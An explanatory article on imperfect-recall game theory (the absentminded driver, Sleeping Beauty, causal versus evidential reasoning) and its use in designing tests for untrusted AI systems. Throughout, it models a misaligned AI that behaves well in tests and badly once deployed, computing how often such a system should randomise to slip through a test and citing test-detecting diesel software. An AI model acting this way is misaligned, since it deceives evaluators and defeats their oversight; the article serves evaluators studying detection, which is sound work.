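# Imperfect-recall games and the design of tests for untrusted AI systems

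## Background: why a copied and reset AI system is a forgetful player

In an imperfect-recall game, a player loses information it once had, such as which move it made earlier or whether it has moved at all. The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades afterwards most game theorists studied games with perfect recall. AI has since given them a reason to study imperfect recall. A developer can copy an AI system, run the copies separately and reset each one to the same starting state, so a copy working on a task may be unable to tell whether the task is real or a test, or how many other copies have already faced it.

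### The problem of the recognisable test

Systems that behave differently when they detect a test are older than AI. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche equipped certain diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

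*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim that if an AI system acts strategically, can tell tests from real use, and cares only about what happens in real use, then its behaviour in tests carries no information about its behaviour afterwards. The one exception is that a test can still show that a system is at least capable of something. A system counts as acting strategically here if it behaves as if it were reasoning about the test. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. The experimenters wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked the replication rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in those episodes.

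An untrusted model is an AI system that may have aims its operator does not share and may act strategically on them. It is tested because the operator does not know whether it has such aims. The evaluator is whoever tests the system and decides whether to deploy it. An evaluator can set tests, watch some of the system's real work, resample (ask again for an answer to the same input) and withhold deployment. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes an evaluator with fewer powers than an employer has over an employee. This evaluator cannot remove the bad action from the system's options or punish the system, but it can simulate the task, erase the system's memory of the simulation, and refuse to deploy.

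Erasing the system's memory matters as much as making the simulation realistic. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that for a system to be unable to tell tests from deployment, it must forget whether it has already acted in a test. If the evaluator always runs one test before deployment, a system that remembers a test knows that it is now deployed, however lifelike the test was.

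### Trees, information sets and forgetting

A game tree shows every way a game can run. It starts at a single node. Each node before the end belongs to a player or to chance, and each branch out of a node is an action. Each path stops at an end point that lists the players' payoffs. The branches at a chance node have fixed probabilities, as in a die roll.

An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. The player knows the whole game tree and which information set it is in, but not which point in the set it has reached. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, since the player could otherwise use the differences to tell the points apart. A strategy must also prescribe the same thing at every point in the set.

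Suppose that chance tosses a coin out of sight and the player then bets on heads or tails. The two points at which the player may be betting form one information set, but the player has forgotten nothing, because it never saw the coin. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and it is compatible with perfect recall. If the player instead sees the coin but forgets the result before betting, the two points still form one information set, but the player now has imperfect recall, because it once had the missing information.

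A player can also forget its own moves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of a footballer taking a penalty. The footballer picks left or right before the whistle, forgets that pick, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if both picks are the same.

A formal definition separates these cases. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's experience at a decision point as the ordered list of information sets the player has passed through and the actions it took there. A player has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. The hidden-coin game meets this condition. The penalty game does not, because one point's experience contains "left" and the other's contains "right". Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's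 Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's own explanation that the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices".

A player is absentminded when one run of the game passes through the same information set more than once. The standard example is a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether there was an earlier one. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) split perfect recall into three independent requirements: the player never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and its past, present and future have an unambiguous order. They class absentmindedness as a failure of the third requirement, since the driver's situation "at an exit" comes both before and after itself.

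A step counter would stop the driver from being absentminded. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) deals only with games in which every player knows how many actions came before. This rules out absentmindedness, because two points on the same path always come after different numbers of actions. Likewise, a copy of an AI system under test would not be absentminded if it could read a reliable count of earlier runs.

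### Three kinds of strategy, and Kuhn's theorem

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one pure strategy at random before the game starts and follows it throughout. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the player draws a new action at every visit.

By Kuhn's theorem, the timing of the draw does not matter under perfect recall. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches every point of the tree with the same probability. A player that remembers its earlier moves can make its later probabilities depend on them, so it loses nothing by drawing at each move. Most textbooks give only this direction, but as Foo and Schipper note, Kuhn also proved the converse: if every mixed strategy in a game has a behavioural equivalent, the game has perfect recall.

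*Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) shows by examples that the equivalence can fail in both directions without perfect recall. The footballer, for instance, has a mixed strategy with no behavioural equivalent. The footballer can toss a coin at the outset and pick left both times on heads and right both times on tails. The picks then always agree, and the goalkeeper cannot predict the side. Under a behavioural strategy, the footballer picks left with probability p before the whistle and, independently, with probability q before the kick. The picks disagree with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, and in either case the goalkeeper can predict the side.

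This affects whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Tewolde and colleagues explain that the penalty game has one in mixed strategies but none in behavioural strategies. They still set mixed strategies aside, because using one toss for both picks would be a form of memory. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) also regard behavioural strategies as the more natural class under imperfect recall, and accept that an equilibrium may not exist.

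The driver shows the opposite failure. The driver has two pure strategies, "always continue" and "always exit". Neither takes the second exit, so no mixture of them does either. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit takes the second one a quarter of the time.

### The one-test game

The smallest testing game in Kovařík and colleagues has three steps. The evaluator gives a task to one copy of the system and observes whether it takes the good or the bad action. The evaluator then decides whether to deploy the system. If the evaluator deploys it, a second copy faces what looks like the same task, and this time the action has effects in the world.

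Chen and colleagues put a chance move in front, which makes the system either aligned (it wants what the evaluator wants) or misaligned. The system knows which it is. The evaluator sees only the test result, so after a good result the aligned and the misaligned case lie in one of its information sets, and after a bad result they lie in another. The payoffs depend only on deployment:

| End of the game | Evaluator | Misaligned system |
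| --- | --- | --- |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment, good action | G | −1 |
| Deployment, bad action | −1 | R |

Both G and R are positive, and an aligned system has the same payoffs as the evaluator. The misaligned system would rather not be deployed than be deployed and take the good action, which is a deliberately unfavourable assumption.

If the system can tell the test from deployment, its two decision points lie in separate information sets. The misaligned system then takes the good action in the test and the bad one in deployment, as the diesel cars did. If the evaluator deploys systems that pass, the system collects R every time. If the system cannot tell the test from deployment, both decision points lie in one information set. A run that reaches deployment goes through that set twice, so the system is absentminded in the same sense as the driver.

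The deployed copy never took the test, so it can be said to have forgotten the test only if the player is the system and not the individual copy. Piccione and Rubinstein find this reading in a 1957 paper by John Isbell, where the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests, act at different moments and follow common instructions. The organisation "forgets" whenever one agent cannot tell the next what it has seen. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, teach the idea with a player who sends two proxies into a game with the same strategy. When a proxy arrives, it does not know whether the other has already come. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the same reading to AI. They note that several running instances of the same source code can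 count as one agent, and that the instance in the real world generally lacks the information the simulated one had.

Treating a copied and reset AI system as one forgetful player requires two assumptions, and either can be false. The first is that the copies follow the same rule. Identical copies with identical inputs have the same probability of taking each action, so they cannot assign good behavior to the copy in the test and misbehavior to the copy in deployment. Two ordinary teammates with separate roles could do so, which is why a model with two separate players would be inaccurate here. The second assumption is that the copy under test cares about what the deployed copy will achieve. A system that wanted only a high score in its present episode would have no reason to pass a test for the sake of a later copy, so this game would not describe it.

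Piccione and Rubinstein also exclude external aids to memory, so their model does not cover a system that could leave notes for its later copies. In other respects the model suits machines better than people, because a developer decides what an AI system retains, while human forgetting is erratic. Schlegel and Sun observe that a language model can be split into instances that each hold their own information, and that secure hardware can make a promise to delete that information credible to outsiders.

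### Why a forgetful player gains by randomising

A single player with perfect recall never strictly gains by randomising. If the player's behaviour is fixed everywhere except at one information set, the expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs from the actions available there, weighted by the probabilities the player chooses. This holds because each run passes through that set at most once. Since an average cannot exceed its largest term, the player can put all the weight on the best action without losing anything. Repeating this at every information set gives a pure strategy at least as good as the original. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Isbell, need only the absence of absentmindedness for this argument. It therefore also covers the footballer, who is forgetful but not absentminded. When the goal is empty, he gains nothing by tossing a coin and can simply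 play "left, left".

Absentmindedness breaks the argument because the same probability now counts twice in one run. Take the one-test game with an evaluator that deploys after a good result and only then, and let γ be the probability that the misaligned system takes the good action. It passes the test with probability γ. In deployment it then gains R with probability 1 − γ and loses 1 with probability γ, so its expected payoff is

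γ × [(1 − γ)R − γ].

When R = 3, the pure strategy "always good" (γ = 1) passes the test and earns −1, while "always bad" (γ = 0) fails the test and earns 0. A fair coin earns 0.5, and the best choice, γ = 3/8, earns 9/16. The system gets a positive payoff only when it takes the good action and then the bad one. No pure strategy can do this, because a pure strategy takes the same action at both points. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general case. Every absentminded decision problem has an end point that can be reached only by taking two different actions at the same information set. If the payoff is 1 at that end point and 0 everywhere else, every pure strategy earns 0, while any behavioural strategy that gives each action a positive probability earns more than 0.

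In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues model copies through imperfect recall, and not only through hidden information, because copies can do better by randomising separately. Their example is a recommendation system that runs on many phones, out of contact with its operator for a day, while the operator wants to learn what users like. Under any pure strategy, every phone shows the same content and the operator learns very little, so each phone should randomise on its own. In a single-player model with perfect recall, randomising never does better than the best pure strategy.

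The test is useful to the evaluator because the misaligned system has to randomise. When R = 3 and γ = 3/8, the system fails its one test with probability 5/8, whereas a system that recognised the test would never fail it.

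## The absent-minded driver: the plan and the choice on the road

Like the misaligned system in the one-test game, the absentminded driver has to choose one probability for two occasions that he cannot tell apart. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, he sits in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway with two junctions. If he exits at the first, he ends up in a dangerous area (payoff 0). If he exits at the second, he gets home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). He already knows in the bar that he will not be able to tell the junctions apart.

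The driver's problem differs from the testing game only in its payoffs. Continuing corresponds to the good action, and exiting to the bad one. A driver who exits at the first junction is like a system that fails its test, and a driver who exits at the second is like a system that passes and then misbehaves in deployment.

### The puzzle without randomising

Suppose first that the driver cannot toss a coin. "Always exit" then pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1, so he plans to continue.

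He sets off and comes to a junction. A driver who always continues passes both junctions on every trip, so this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is twice the plan's payoff. He now wants to exit, although his preferences haven't changed since the bar and he has learned nothing, since he already knew he would reach a junction.

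Exiting is not a stable conclusion either. If he exits at junctions, he would have left at the first one he met, so this must be the first, and he should continue.

The driver has a reason to abandon his plan even though his tastes haven't changed and he has received no new information, which are causes economists already recognized. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the puzzle to a conflict between two principles that seem sound. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless their preferences or information change. The other is that a person should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given their present beliefs. The driver's plan satisfies the first principle but violates the second.

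### The best plan in the bar

Randomising improves the plan but does not remove the puzzle. Let p be the probability that the driver continues at a junction, drawn afresh each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction, which has an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 5/4, and always continuing gives 1.

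To judge the plan again at a junction, the driver needs a belief about which junction it is. Piccione and Rubinstein derive this belief from long-run frequencies. If the driver made the trip many times, he would reach the first junction every time and the second on a fraction p of trips. The first junction would then account for 1/(1 + p) of all his visits to junctions, so he believes he is there with that probability. When p = 2/3, the probability is 3/5.

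They also describe a rule that divides the weight of each trip equally among its junctions, and they consider it reasonable too. For a driver who tosses a fair coin, the probability of being at the first junction is 2/3 using frequencies and 3/4 using equal division. The puzzle arises under both rules, and the calculations below use frequencies.

### If the new choice also covers the road ahead

At the junction, the driver considers replacing p with some new probability q of continuing. Suppose he assumes that q will apply here and at any junction still to come. If he is at the first junction, q is worth 4q − 3q², as it would have been in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Weighting the two cases by his beliefs gives

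[4q − 3q² + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p).

This is highest at q = (4 − 3p)/6. For a driver following the best plan, p = 2/3 and so q = 1/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he had planned, which seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

The new rule is also unstable. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 is more likely to be at the first junction, and when he reconsiders he prefers 1/2. From 1/2 he moves to 5/12, and each further revision brings him closer to the one value he would keep. Setting q = p gives 9p = 4, so p = 4/9, and he exits with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy, meaning that the driver never wants to change it once he is on the road. The economist Bart Lipman described the same approach in the exchange that followed.

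Consistency of this kind lowers the driver's average payoff over repeated trips. Judged from the bar, p = 4/9 has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the plan he abandoned.

The loss arises because the driver uses q for the junction ahead but still uses p to work out how likely he is to have passed one already. If he settles on q whenever he reaches a junction, he also settled on it at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein recognise the difficulty. In the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the person does. "Being at the second junction" does depend on it, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. They suggest that one way out is to give up maximising expected payoff in cases like this. They do not defend 4/9 as the right choice, and they say that committing to the best plan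 is obviously the correct rule. They are puzzled that ordinary reasoning at the junction leads the driver away from that plan.

### If the driver can change only what he does now

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that "there is no paradox or inconsistency". Their premises are that the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is, and that he knows he must follow the same reasoning at both junctions.

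The calculation then has to change. The driver takes it as given that he continues with probability p at the other junction, and he compares the two actions open to him now. Exiting pays 4 if he is at the second junction and nothing otherwise, so it is worth

4p / (1 + p).

Continuing pays 1 if he is at the second junction. If he is at the first, it takes him to the second, where he exits with probability 1 − p and continues with probability p. It is therefore worth

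[4(1 − p) + p + p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 2p) / (1 + p).

Exiting and continuing are equally good when 4p = 4 − 2p, so p = 2/3, and each is then worth 8/5. If p were lower, he would do better to continue, and if it were higher, he would do better to exit. The planning-stage optimum is thus the only strategy that he has no reason to depart from at a junction. Game theorists call this a multiselves equilibrium, meaning a strategy from which a player can't gain by deviating at a single visit to an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein had already included this calculation in their original paper, with thanks to Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions. They also proved that the best plan in any decision problem passes this check, though a strategy can pass it without being the best plan.

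This solution has two limits. First, at p = 2/3 the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so at the junction he has no reason to leave the plan, but also no reason beyond the plan itself to use exactly those odds. Second, the solution depends on randomising. With p = 1, the two formulas give 2 for exiting and 1 for continuing, so the original puzzle returns even though the driver now changes only his present choice. A driver who cannot randomise has no stable choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist on this version for this reason in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They argue that rational choice is always choice from a given set of options, and that nothing guarantees the set includes a randomising device.

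### Why the trip looks better from the road

A second oddity, easily confused with the first, is that the best plan is worth 4/3 when the driver is in the bar but 8/5 when he is at a junction. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out in the 1997 exchange that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip before setting out, but would refuse to sell at that price once he reached a junction.

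The gap arises because an average over junction visits gives more weight to trips with nonzero payoffs. In nine typical trips under the best plan, the driver exits at the first junction three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times. The payoffs add up to 12, or 4/3 per trip. The three trips that end at the first junction have a payoff of 0 and include one visit each. The other six include two visits each, which makes fifteen visits in all. An average over visits counts the payoffs of those six trips twice, which gives 24/15 = 8/5. If each trip's weight is divided among its visits, as in the alternative belief rule, the value on the road is 4/3 again.

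Aumann, Hart and Perry treat this effect separately in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger can buy a lottery ticket at each junction. The ticket is a bad buy at the start, yet a passenger who buys one at every junction expects to gain $5, because the tickets bought at the second junction more than make up for the others. Buying at every junction is both the best plan in advance and the best choice on the spot. A bet can thus look better on the road than it did at the start without giving anyone a reason to change the plan.

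### Does a change of mind carry over?

The remaining dispute is over whether the driver may assume that changing his mind now will also change what he does at the next junction. Aumann and colleagues say he may not. The driver can coordinate his two choices only in the bar, and in their view he would need some "mysterious psychic process" to control the other junction from where he is.

Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the next junction will look exactly like this one, and the same man will reason about it with the same information. They ask in return what psychic process lets him believe that a change now is a single event and no evidence about what he will do next. This disagreement is close to the one between causal decision theory, which varies the present choice and holds the others fixed, and evidential decision theory, which treats the present choice as evidence about every choice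 made in the same information set.

Their reply also contains a version of the problem in which a change made at one junction certainly carries over to any later one. The driver has a program that computes the rational strategy for any problem of this form, and he runs it at each junction. After giving its answer, the program offers him two keys. Pressing Y carries out the answer, and pressing N replaces the program with one that continues with some stated probability at this junction and any later one. Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If the driver believes that he pressed Y at any earlier junction, his expected payoff is 1.8 from pressing N and 1.6 from pressing Y. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 would give him no reason to press N, whatever the replacement.

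The example shows that control over later choices can be an ordinary fact about the set-up. It is a weaker argument for changing the plan. A driver who would press N at this junction would also have pressed it at the first, and so would have continued with probability 1/3 throughout. That policy is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip, while always pressing Y is worth 4/3. The promised 1.8 is correct only if he would have pressed Y a few minutes earlier.

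Halpern tried to avoid the problem by having the driver reconsider only on his first visit. If the driver is sure that he is at the first junction, the calculation on the road is the same as the one in the bar, and 2/3 is still optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein accept the arithmetic but find the belief hard to justify. A driver might reason that he would have changed his mind at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change the plan now, he must be at the first junction. By the same logic, he should also be able to infer something from being willing to keep the plan, but that gives him no reason to rule out the second junction.

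### Redrawing the tree

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the way the problem is modeled. He argues that decision problems can and should be drawn so that no path crosses an information set twice, and a tree drawn this way does not produce the paradox.

For the driver, this means replacing one man with two agents who have the same payoffs. Chance decides which of them acts at the first junction, with equal odds. The other acts at the second, if the trip gets that far. Each agent has an information set of its own, and neither acts twice on the same trip. If they continue with probabilities a and b, their shared expected payoff is

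2a + 2b − 3ab.

The first agent gains by continuing more often if b is below 2/3 and by exiting more often if b is above 2/3. The second agent's best choice depends on a in the same way, so the only equilibrium in which both agents continue with the same probability is a = b = 2/3, with a payoff of 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein object partly because the redrawn game has other equilibria. If one agent always continues and the other always exits, they get home half the time and earn 2 on average, which no strategy in the original problem can achieve. The redrawn game therefore differs from the original unless the agents must act alike, as identical copies must. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anyone at a junction thinks of himself as two agents who each take the other's action as given. They say that redrawing the problem this way assumes that the driver has no control over his later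 actions, which is the point at issue.

### Forgetting without a repeated junction

Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) reaches a conclusion similar to Aumann's from a game in which nobody is absentminded. A player can stop at once for 3 or enter a gamble. If she enters, she holds 2 and sees whether chance has moved left or right. She can then leave with the 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets which way chance moved and has to guess. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one leaves her with nothing.

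Her best plan is to enter, leave if she sees left, go on if she sees right, and then name right. Its expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. If she enters and sees left, then by the ordinary test of consistency she should change the plan, go on and name left, to get 5 instead of 2. Battigalli objects that she cannot carry out the second half of the change, because when she comes to name a side she will remember only the original plan. Under that plan she goes on only after seeing right, so she will conclude that chance moved right, name right and lose.

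From this he derives a weaker standard, which he calls constrained time consistency. A player who reconsiders may change what she does now, but she must expect to follow the original plan at every later information set that the plan could have reached. Every best plan meets this standard, but so do some inferior ones, such as going on only after left and then naming left, which is worth 3.5.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits a team whose members cannot communicate well, but they deny that it covers every kind of forgetting. An officer watching a battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Likewise, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. The right standard of consistency then depends on whether the later self will remember a changed decision, even after forgetting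 the reasons for it, and a game tree with information sets does not record this.

Piccione and Rubinstein end the exchange without choosing a solution. Each assumption about what the driver controls removes the puzzle in a different way, and they think decision theory cannot single out one assumption as right. They agree with the economist Ken Binmore, who expected the matter to stay mysterious until theorists had adequate models of the players as algorithms.

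### Absent-minded drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought the usual methods could not make subjects absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's version, which replaces the one forgetful driver with two people. When they repeatedly re-paired subjects at random, behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the best plan. In fixed pairs, one partner learned to exit and the other to stay on, which Piccione and Rubinstein had pointed out is impossible for a single driver.

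Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, did manage to make people forget. Their 54 students had five seconds at a time to choose "exit" or "stay" on a road map while also matching letters for money. Each map came up twice among many others, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later memory test, the students recognised maps barely better than by guessing, with 7.5 correct answers out of 14. One map had the driver's payoffs with 1 added to each, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. On that map, 65% took the first exit, about twice the rate in the best plan. When the students later programmed a car that had to do the same at both exits, most chose to stay, and 54% of the students planned to stay but had taken the first exit when choosing on the road.

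Those figures fit the paradox, but another map in the same experiment makes them harder to interpret. Its payoffs were 2 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 4 at the end, so staying on the road was best both when planning and when driving. Yet 64% took the first exit there too, so something other than the paradox must have caused some of the exits. The comparison between plan and action was also uneven, because the students could vary their choices on the road but had to program a single action for both exits when planning.

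Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed that second flaw in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. Their 144 participants had no time limit and set the odds at each stage by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". In the planning stage, one urn served for both junctions. In the action stage, each map appeared twice, and participants filled an urn each time. The average probability of continuing was lower on the road than in the plan for all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in 37 of these 40 comparisons. The probability on the road averaged 69% of the planned one where the experimenters relied on participants to forget, and 85% where the computer randomly matched urns to junctions so that a good memory didn't help.

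Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts this direction, but the participants were probably not making that calculation. Levati and colleagues asked some of them to guess which junction they were at. Those who guessed the second junction exited more often, even when the computer's random draw had made the guess no better than a coin toss. They seem to have acted partly as if they knew where they were.

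## When the planned choice and the choice on the spot agree

The driver's puzzle involves two separate questions: how likely he should think it is that he is at each junction, and what would change if he changed his mind. Later authors answer the first with a rule for beliefs and the second with a decision theory. They have found that two combinations of these never give a player a reason to depart from its best plan, and that both lose this property if their rules for beliefs are swapped.

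### Two rules for beliefs

Philosophers usually discuss the beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made widely known in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the Monday awakening. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

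Thirders answer 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so they think waking gives her no evidence about the coin. In game-theoretic terms, her three possible awakenings form one information set. If the coin lands tails, play passes through that set twice, so Beauty is absentminded.

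Tewolde and colleagues (2023) define both rules for any single-player game. Thirding gives each decision point a probability equal to the chance of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to the information set. A run with two visits therefore gets twice the weight of an equally likely run with one. Double halfing gives each complete run that reaches the information set a probability equal to the chance of that run divided by the chance of reaching the set at all, so a run counts once however many visits it contains. For the driver, thirding is the calculation from long-run frequencies, and double halfing is the one that divides each trip's weight equally among its junctions.

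A double halfer is so called because she keeps her probability of heads at 1/2 both when she wakes and when she is told that it is Monday. She doesn't change it on Monday because heads runs and tails runs are equally likely and both include a Monday awakening. On David Lewis's version of halfing, Beauty should instead raise her probability from 1/2 to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday. If she follows Lewis, she knows on Sunday that she will make this change. Someone can therefore sell her, but not a double halfer, one bet on Sunday and another on Monday that together lose money however the coin lands.

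The dispute over the right answer continues. Schwarz argues in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that the answer depends on whether rationality requires a person's beliefs at different times to fit together. If it does, halfing is more plausible, and if it does not, thirding follows. An evaluator does not have to settle the dispute, because neither rule determines what a player does without a decision theory.

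### What a change of mind alters

Newcomb's problem is the standard case that separates causal decision theory (CDT) from evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot affect their contents and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so can expect $1,000,000, while agents who take both can expect $1,000.

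In a game with absentmindedness, a player who follows CDT considers changing its action only at the current visit to an information set. A player who follows EDT assumes it would make the same change at every visit to that set, including any past visits. Under both theories, the player's behaviour at other information sets stays fixed.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's treatment of the driver is thus CDT with thirding. The rule that led the driver to exit with probability 5/9 fits neither theory, because it assumes that a change of mind applies at later junctions but not at earlier ones.

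### Causal reasoning with thirding

The one-test game shows what each combination predicts. With R = 1 and an evaluator that again deploys only after a good result, the misaligned system's expected payoff is γ(1 − 2γ). Its best plan is therefore γ = 1/4, which gives an expected payoff of 1/8. The calculations for this game apply the published rules but do not come from any of the papers.

Suppose that a copy now faces the task and reasons by CDT with thirding. As with the driver's two junctions, it is in the test with probability 1/(1 + γ) and in deployment with probability γ/(1 + γ). If it is in the test, the good action leads to deployment, which is worth 1 − 2γ, and the bad action is worth 0. If it is in deployment, the good action costs 1 and the bad action gains 1. The good action is better by

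[(1 − 2γ) − 2γ] / (1 + γ) = (1 − 4γ) / (1 + γ).

This is zero at γ = 1/4, so the copy has no reason to depart from the plan.

The numerator, 1 − 4γ, is also the slope of the planned payoff γ(1 − 2γ). Tewolde and colleagues show that, in general, the slope of the planned payoff with respect to an action's probability equals the expected number of visits multiplied by the value that CDT with thirding gives to that action. If a player raises the probability of an action very slightly at every visit, the change will almost never affect two visits in the same run. The total effect is therefore close to the sum of the effects of changing one visit at a time, with each visit weighted by how often it occurs. Thirding uses the same weights. At the best plan, no small shift raises the expected payoff, so no change at a single visit can look profitable either. This explains Piccione and Rubinstein's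 result that the best plan always passes this check.

### Evidential reasoning with double halfing

The other consistent combination is EDT with double halfing. Tewolde and colleagues credit the general result to 2022 work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, and parts of it to Piccione and Rubinstein.

An evidential player assumes that a new choice would apply at every visit, so it compares complete runs under the old strategy with complete runs under the new one. Double halfing weights each run by its ordinary probability, divided by the chance of reaching the information set. The player must reach the set before it can act there, so its choices inside the set do not affect that chance, and the division rescales every option equally. The player therefore repeats the calculation it made in advance, restricted to the probabilities at this information set. In the one-test game every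 run begins in the set, so the copy maximises γ(1 − 2γ) again and chooses 1/4.

Both combinations thus accept the best plan, but EDT with double halfing is stricter. Every strategy that passes its check also passes the check of CDT with thirding, but some strategies pass only the CDT check. Without absentmindedness the two checks are identical, because the theories differ only in how they treat a second visit to an information set, and no run includes one.

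### How the other combinations go wrong

With thirding, an evidential player counts long runs twice. Thirding already gives extra weight to runs with two visits, because each visit is a place where the player might be. EDT then credits the present choice with its consequences at both visits. In the one-test game, a copy that is in the test expects γ(1 − 2γ), and a copy in deployment expects 1 − 2γ. With thirding's probabilities, the average is

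2γ(1 − 2γ) / (1 + γ).

This is highest at γ = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22. The copy takes the bad action more often than the plan prescribes because it overestimates its chance of being in a run that reaches deployment, and so has less reason to protect its chance of passing the test. At γ = 1/4, only a quarter of runs reach deployment, but they contain 40% of all visits.

A CDT player that uses double halfing errs the other way, thinking a test more likely than the frequencies warrant. Under equal division, the test has probability 1 − γ/2 and deployment γ/2. With these beliefs, the player has a reason to change its strategy unless γ is about 0.31.

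The rule behind the driver's 5/9 has the largest effect. Under it, a copy that currently uses probability γ prefers a new probability q = (1 − 2γ)/4 for this visit and any later one. Starting from the best plan of 1/4, the copy would switch to 1/8, and the only probability it would keep is 1/6.

| How the system reasons | Probability of the good action, γ | Chance of failing the test | Average payoff per run |
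| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans in advance | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 |
| CDT with thirding | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 |
| EDT with double halfing | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.22 | 78% | 0.124 |
| CDT with double halfing | 0.31 | 69% | 0.117 |
| New choice also governs later visits, with thirding | 0.17 | 83% | 0.111 |

Even evaluators who know the payoffs exactly must also know how the system reasons to predict how often the test will catch it. The differences are modest at R = 1 but grow with the system's gain from misbehaving. When R is very large, the chance of failing approaches 50% for the consistent combinations, 59% for EDT with thirding, 67% for the forward-looking rule and only 41% for CDT with double halfing. Evaluators who need a guaranteed detection rate should plan around the lowest figure among the rules they cannot exclude. They should not assume that inconsistent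 reasoning makes a system easier to catch, since one kind of inconsistency makes the system more cautious.

### Dutch books

Philosophers have also tested these combinations by asking whether a bettor could exploit them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, accepted one by one, that each look favourable but together lose money whatever happens.

Piccione and Rubinstein made a closely related argument in 1997, using an example with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. Each time Beauty wakes, she is offered a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. If she gives each side a probability of 1/2 and considers only the present bet, she accepts. Over the whole experiment, she then has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, because after tails she makes the bet twice.

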